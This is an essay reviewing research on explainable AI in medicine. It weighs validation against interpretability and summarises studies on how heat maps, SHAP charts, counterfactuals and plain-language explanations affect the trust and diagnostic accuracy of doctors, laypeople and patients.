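Some writers think medicine should judge AI mainly by results like those in the table. The philosopher Alex John London argued for this in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). *Machine learning in medicine* (Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman, 2021) summarizes his argument. People overestimate how much of medical expertise can be explained. Doctors rely on a mixture of anecdote, association, experiment and causal theory, and they prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. London concluded that repeatedly validating a model's performance should take priority over interpretability, which can mislead.

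Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues were more critical of the explanation methods themselves in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). A heat map may show that a model used part of a lung without showing what it detected there. Doctors then have to work that out themselves, and they may assume that the model detected what they would have looked for. Ghassemi and colleagues thought such methods could help developers examine a model's general behaviour, but could not reassure a doctor about one patient. They recommended thorough validation for that purpose.

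Babic and colleagues call the result of such explanations "ersatz understanding". A doctor reads a plausible reason, fits it into a story about the patient and becomes more confident, without knowing any more about how the model works. Changing a few pixels may also produce a very different explanation. Babic and colleagues compare AI to a drug that doctors prescribe without knowing its mechanism or even how its trials were designed, because they trust the regulator and the other experts who examined it. Babic and colleagues therefore wanted regulators to require more clinical trials, at least for riskier devices. When they wrote, most AI devices had reached the US market by a route that usually involves no trial and requires only substantial equivalence to an existing device.

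Babic and colleagues' criticism, like Rudin's criticism of post hoc methods, applies much more to LIME than to counterfactuals. They even recommend letting people change a model's inputs and see the resulting output. For example, a doctor and the parents of an extremely premature baby could use a decision aid to see how various uncertainties affect the risks and benefits of resuscitation. This is very close to a counterfactual explanation, except that the user chooses the change. Babic and colleagues therefore seem to object mainly to reasons that users have to take on faith.

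Both sides want proof of better outcomes, which is Poon and Sung's third step and the validation camp's main demand. They disagree about whether doctors also need Poon and Sung's first step.

### Which patient will the model get wrong?

Yoon and colleagues reply that good results can hide bad reasoning. Their example is a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the photographs. It could score very well on photographs like those it was trained on but fail on a wolf in a meadow. They also argue that opacity can hide discrimination. Researchers found that an algorithm used in American health insurance was biased against Black patients, but they needed large, detailed datasets and considerable ingenuity to detect it.

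Validation could have caught the problem in both examples. Testing the classifier on wolves in meadows would have exposed its flaw, and researchers did find the insurance algorithm's bias without seeing its reasoning. But it is hard to know which tests to run. If an explanation highlights the snow, a developer knows to try pictures without any. Babic and colleagues accept this use of explanations, as a source of hypotheses for researchers to test. It is a much better use than asking a doctor to interpret a heat map during an appointment.

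Validation also produces averages, but a doctor has to treat individual patients. If 5% of polyps are flat, a polyp detector could find only half of those and about 92% of the rest, and still find 90% overall. A doctor who knows only the overall figure will rely on the software far too much when looking for flat polyps. Drugs don't work for everyone either, but a change of hospital equipment doesn't usually affect how well they work, whereas a new camera can make a polyp detector less accurate.

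Results can also vary between settings. In a single-centre trial, AI reduced the share of early stomach tumours that doctors missed from 27.3% to 6.1%. A later trial with 29,514 people in 24 hospitals found tumours in 1.42% of patients with AI and 1.25% without it, which was not a significant difference. The trials measured different things, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the later result is a reason not to buy software based on the first trial.

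A partial answer is to give doctors more specific validation results. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) describes a controlled study in which 272 participants received information about an AI's performance in one of five ways. Telling them the AI's overall accuracy did not improve their decisions, but telling them how well it had done on similar earlier cases did, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. For the polyp detector, that would mean showing the doctor the 50% figure for flat polyps.

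The participants who made better decisions didn't report understanding the system any better. Wang takes this as a sign that people learn when to rely on a system through exposure to it rather than explanation. This supports Poon and Sung's second step more than their first. But the method works only if there are enough similar cases and the system judges similarity by the right features. If nobody has noticed that flat polyps are a problem, the software may group cases by size or colour and miss the pattern.

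### Explanations make people trust AI more

The clearest effect of explanations is on trust. Ríos-Díaz (2026), in *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, asked 275 Spanish health professionals to rate 16 hypothetical uses of AI, which varied in eight ways. Explainability had a large effect on trust (a regression coefficient of 0.63), similar to that of agreement among the clinical team (0.64) and slightly smaller than that of a familiar interface (0.71). The AI's stated accuracy had a much smaller effect (0.10).

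When researchers asked them directly, however, the professionals in the study by Cadena-Yanez and colleagues ranked clinical validation and freedom from bias above explainability as reasons to trust AI. Both results could be correct, because people may believe that accuracy matters most and still respond more strongly to other things. If so, a poor tool with a familiar screen and a good explanation could win more trust than an accurate tool without them.

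The form of an explanation also affects how much clinicians want to use a system. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations*, 63 surgeons and physicians used a system that advised them on ordering blood before operations. On a five-point scale, they rated how much they would like to use it often. The average was 2.97 when the system gave only a result, 3.63 when it added a SHAP chart, and 4.08 when it also explained the chart in clinical terms. They found all three versions about equally complex.

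*Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a 2025 review, discusses ten studies that connect trust with explanations. In one, a doctor said they were "never surprised" by a psychiatric tool's recommendations. Such a tool may be pleasant to use, but it rarely changes its users' minds. More trust is a benefit only if doctors trusted the tool too little before, and none of these ratings shows whether they did.

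### Correct advice, better explained

Explanations can also improve accuracy, at least when the AI is usually right. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized experiment in which 101 radiologists made 2,020 assessments, either without help or with one of three kinds of output from a language model. The radiologists were most accurate when the output included step-by-step reasoning. Their accuracy was then 12.2% higher than without help, 7.2% higher than with only a diagnosis, and 9.7% higher than with a list of possible diagnoses. The reasoning may have helped them check the model's conclusion against the image. It could help in this way even if it didn't accurately describe how the model reached its answer, because radiologists can judge a medical argument on its merits.

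An earlier paper, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, reports an experiment in which doctors who were not radiologists each reviewed eight cases. They were most accurate when the advice was labeled as coming from an AI system and came with marks on the X-ray showing where to look. But all the advice was correct, so anything that made doctors follow it more closely would have improved their scores. The experiment can't show whether the marks would help doctors reject bad advice.

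### Do explanations expose mistakes?

The best-known test of whether explanations protect doctors from a faulty model is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues. They gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. Some cases came with advice from an ordinary model and others with advice from a deliberately biased one that might, for instance, favour pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw explanations that highlighted the parts of the X-ray the model had supposedly used.

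Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how the advice changed this, in percentage points.

| Advice | Without image explanations | With image explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Clinicians who saw the biased model's explanations lost almost as much accuracy as those who saw no explanation. The explanations were meant to help them notice that the model was using irrelevant parts of the image, so that they would ignore it. Jabbour and colleagues estimated the protective effect at 2.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the explanations may have helped a little or done slight harm. The experiment rules out a large benefit from this kind of explanation for these clinicians, but not from other kinds or from training people to read them.

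Later studies give little reason to think that changing the form of the explanation solves the problem. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians, 88% of whom thought it important for AI to explain a diagnosis. The physicians preferred a written report combined with a box on the image. Yet across all the methods tested, half the participants trusted false diagnoses. The study had no comparison group that saw no explanation, so it doesn't show that explanations caused the misplaced trust, but they didn't prevent it.

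Fluent explanations can make people without medical training less accurate at diagnosis. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports a 2026 study led by Orson Xu, in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with AI assistance. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, the AI gave its prediction and confidence either alone or with similar images, a heat map or a plain-language explanation. When the AI was wrong, a fluent explanation reduced laypeople's accuracy by about 21%. Physicians' accuracy held steady, while medical students deferred to the AI more than physicians did.

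Experience doesn't always protect doctors, however. Ankolekar (2026) cites a study of mammograms in which wrong suggestions from AI biased readers towards the wrong diagnosis whatever their level of experience. That study concerned the AI's advice, whereas Xu's result concerns the explanation added to it, so experienced doctors might recognise a bad explanation but still find it hard to ignore wrong advice.

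The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a more encouraging experiment, in which seven therapists and ten laypeople judged how well stroke patients moved. Counterfactual explanations reduced their reliance on wrong AI outputs by 21% compared with explanations that listed the most important features. The experiment had only 17 participants and needs repeating, but the result makes sense. To follow a counterfactual, a person has to think about what a different answer would require, while a list of features mostly supports the answer already given.

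An explanation can even help because it is unconvincing. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, people sometimes first misread a radiology report and then received a wrong prediction from the AI. When they saw the explanation for that prediction, they changed to the correct answer. The explanation seems to have made them reconsider their own reasoning as well as the AI's.

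None of this can happen unless doctors read the explanation. One HIV clinician interviewed for *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* would open it only if the AI's estimate of a patient's risk conflicted with their own impression. This is a sensible way to save time and focus on the cases where the explanation could change a decision. But it gives no protection when the doctor and the AI make the same mistake.

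The evidence on errors also matters for deciding who is to blame when a patient is harmed. Yoon and colleagues argue that a doctor who could see a model's faulty reasoning and followed it anyway is more responsible than one who could not see it. They point to a 2016 US law that exempted some software from the testing required of medical devices if professionals could independently review the basis for its recommendations. If explanations rarely help doctors notice mistakes, such a rule may protect patients less than lawmakers intended, because it replaces testing with a review that often misses errors.

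### Doctors and patients want different things

A universal method would have to suit both doctors and patients. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (November 2026) reported on a study that used clinical scenarios to compare physicians with people standing in for patients. Both groups valued causal and mechanistic explanations, which describe what causes an illness and how. The stand-ins for patients were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations.

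The shared preference for causal explanations improves the prospects for a universal method, but heat maps, SHAP and counterfactuals cannot satisfy it on their own. These techniques describe the model, while a causal explanation of an illness has to come from medical knowledge. Patients understandably like counterfactuals, which seem to show what would improve their condition, but a change that lowers a model's estimate may not treat the disease.

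The kind of explanation people prefer also depends on the decision. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), laypeople generally rated complete explanations highest, but for loan decisions they preferred to hear what would have got them the loan, or how their case differed from one with another outcome. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), medical experts often combined several kinds of argument in their own explanations, such as a list of symptoms and a comparison with a typical case. They disliked a system that offered the same types of argument for every patient, because they thought a difficult case needed a different explanation from a simple one.

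The explanations clinicians need can also depend on their role and experience. A senior nurse interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* thought junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff did. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews with eight Dutch clinicians and eight AI experts. The experts emphasized technical details and performance measures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to act on an output within their usual work. These small interview studies show that such differences exist, but not how common they are.

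People's preferences are a weak guide to what helps them, though. The dermatology experiment is stronger evidence against giving everyone the same explanation. The same kind of plain-language text that did not reduce physicians' accuracy made laypeople worse at recognizing a wrong diagnosis. A hospital would therefore have to test an explanation separately on each group that will read it, even if both groups say they like it.

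Much of what patients want to know about an AI device is unrelated to how its model reasons. Zhu (2026) found that patients valued information about a device's performance, its regulatory status, its added value and whether a provider oversees it. Such information increased their odds of trusting the device and intending to use it by roughly 50 to 70%. A patient whose colonoscopy involves a polyp detector might reasonably ask how many polyps it misses and whether the doctor will look for them too. Trial results can answer the first question and the doctor can answer the second, without any explanation of how the network works.
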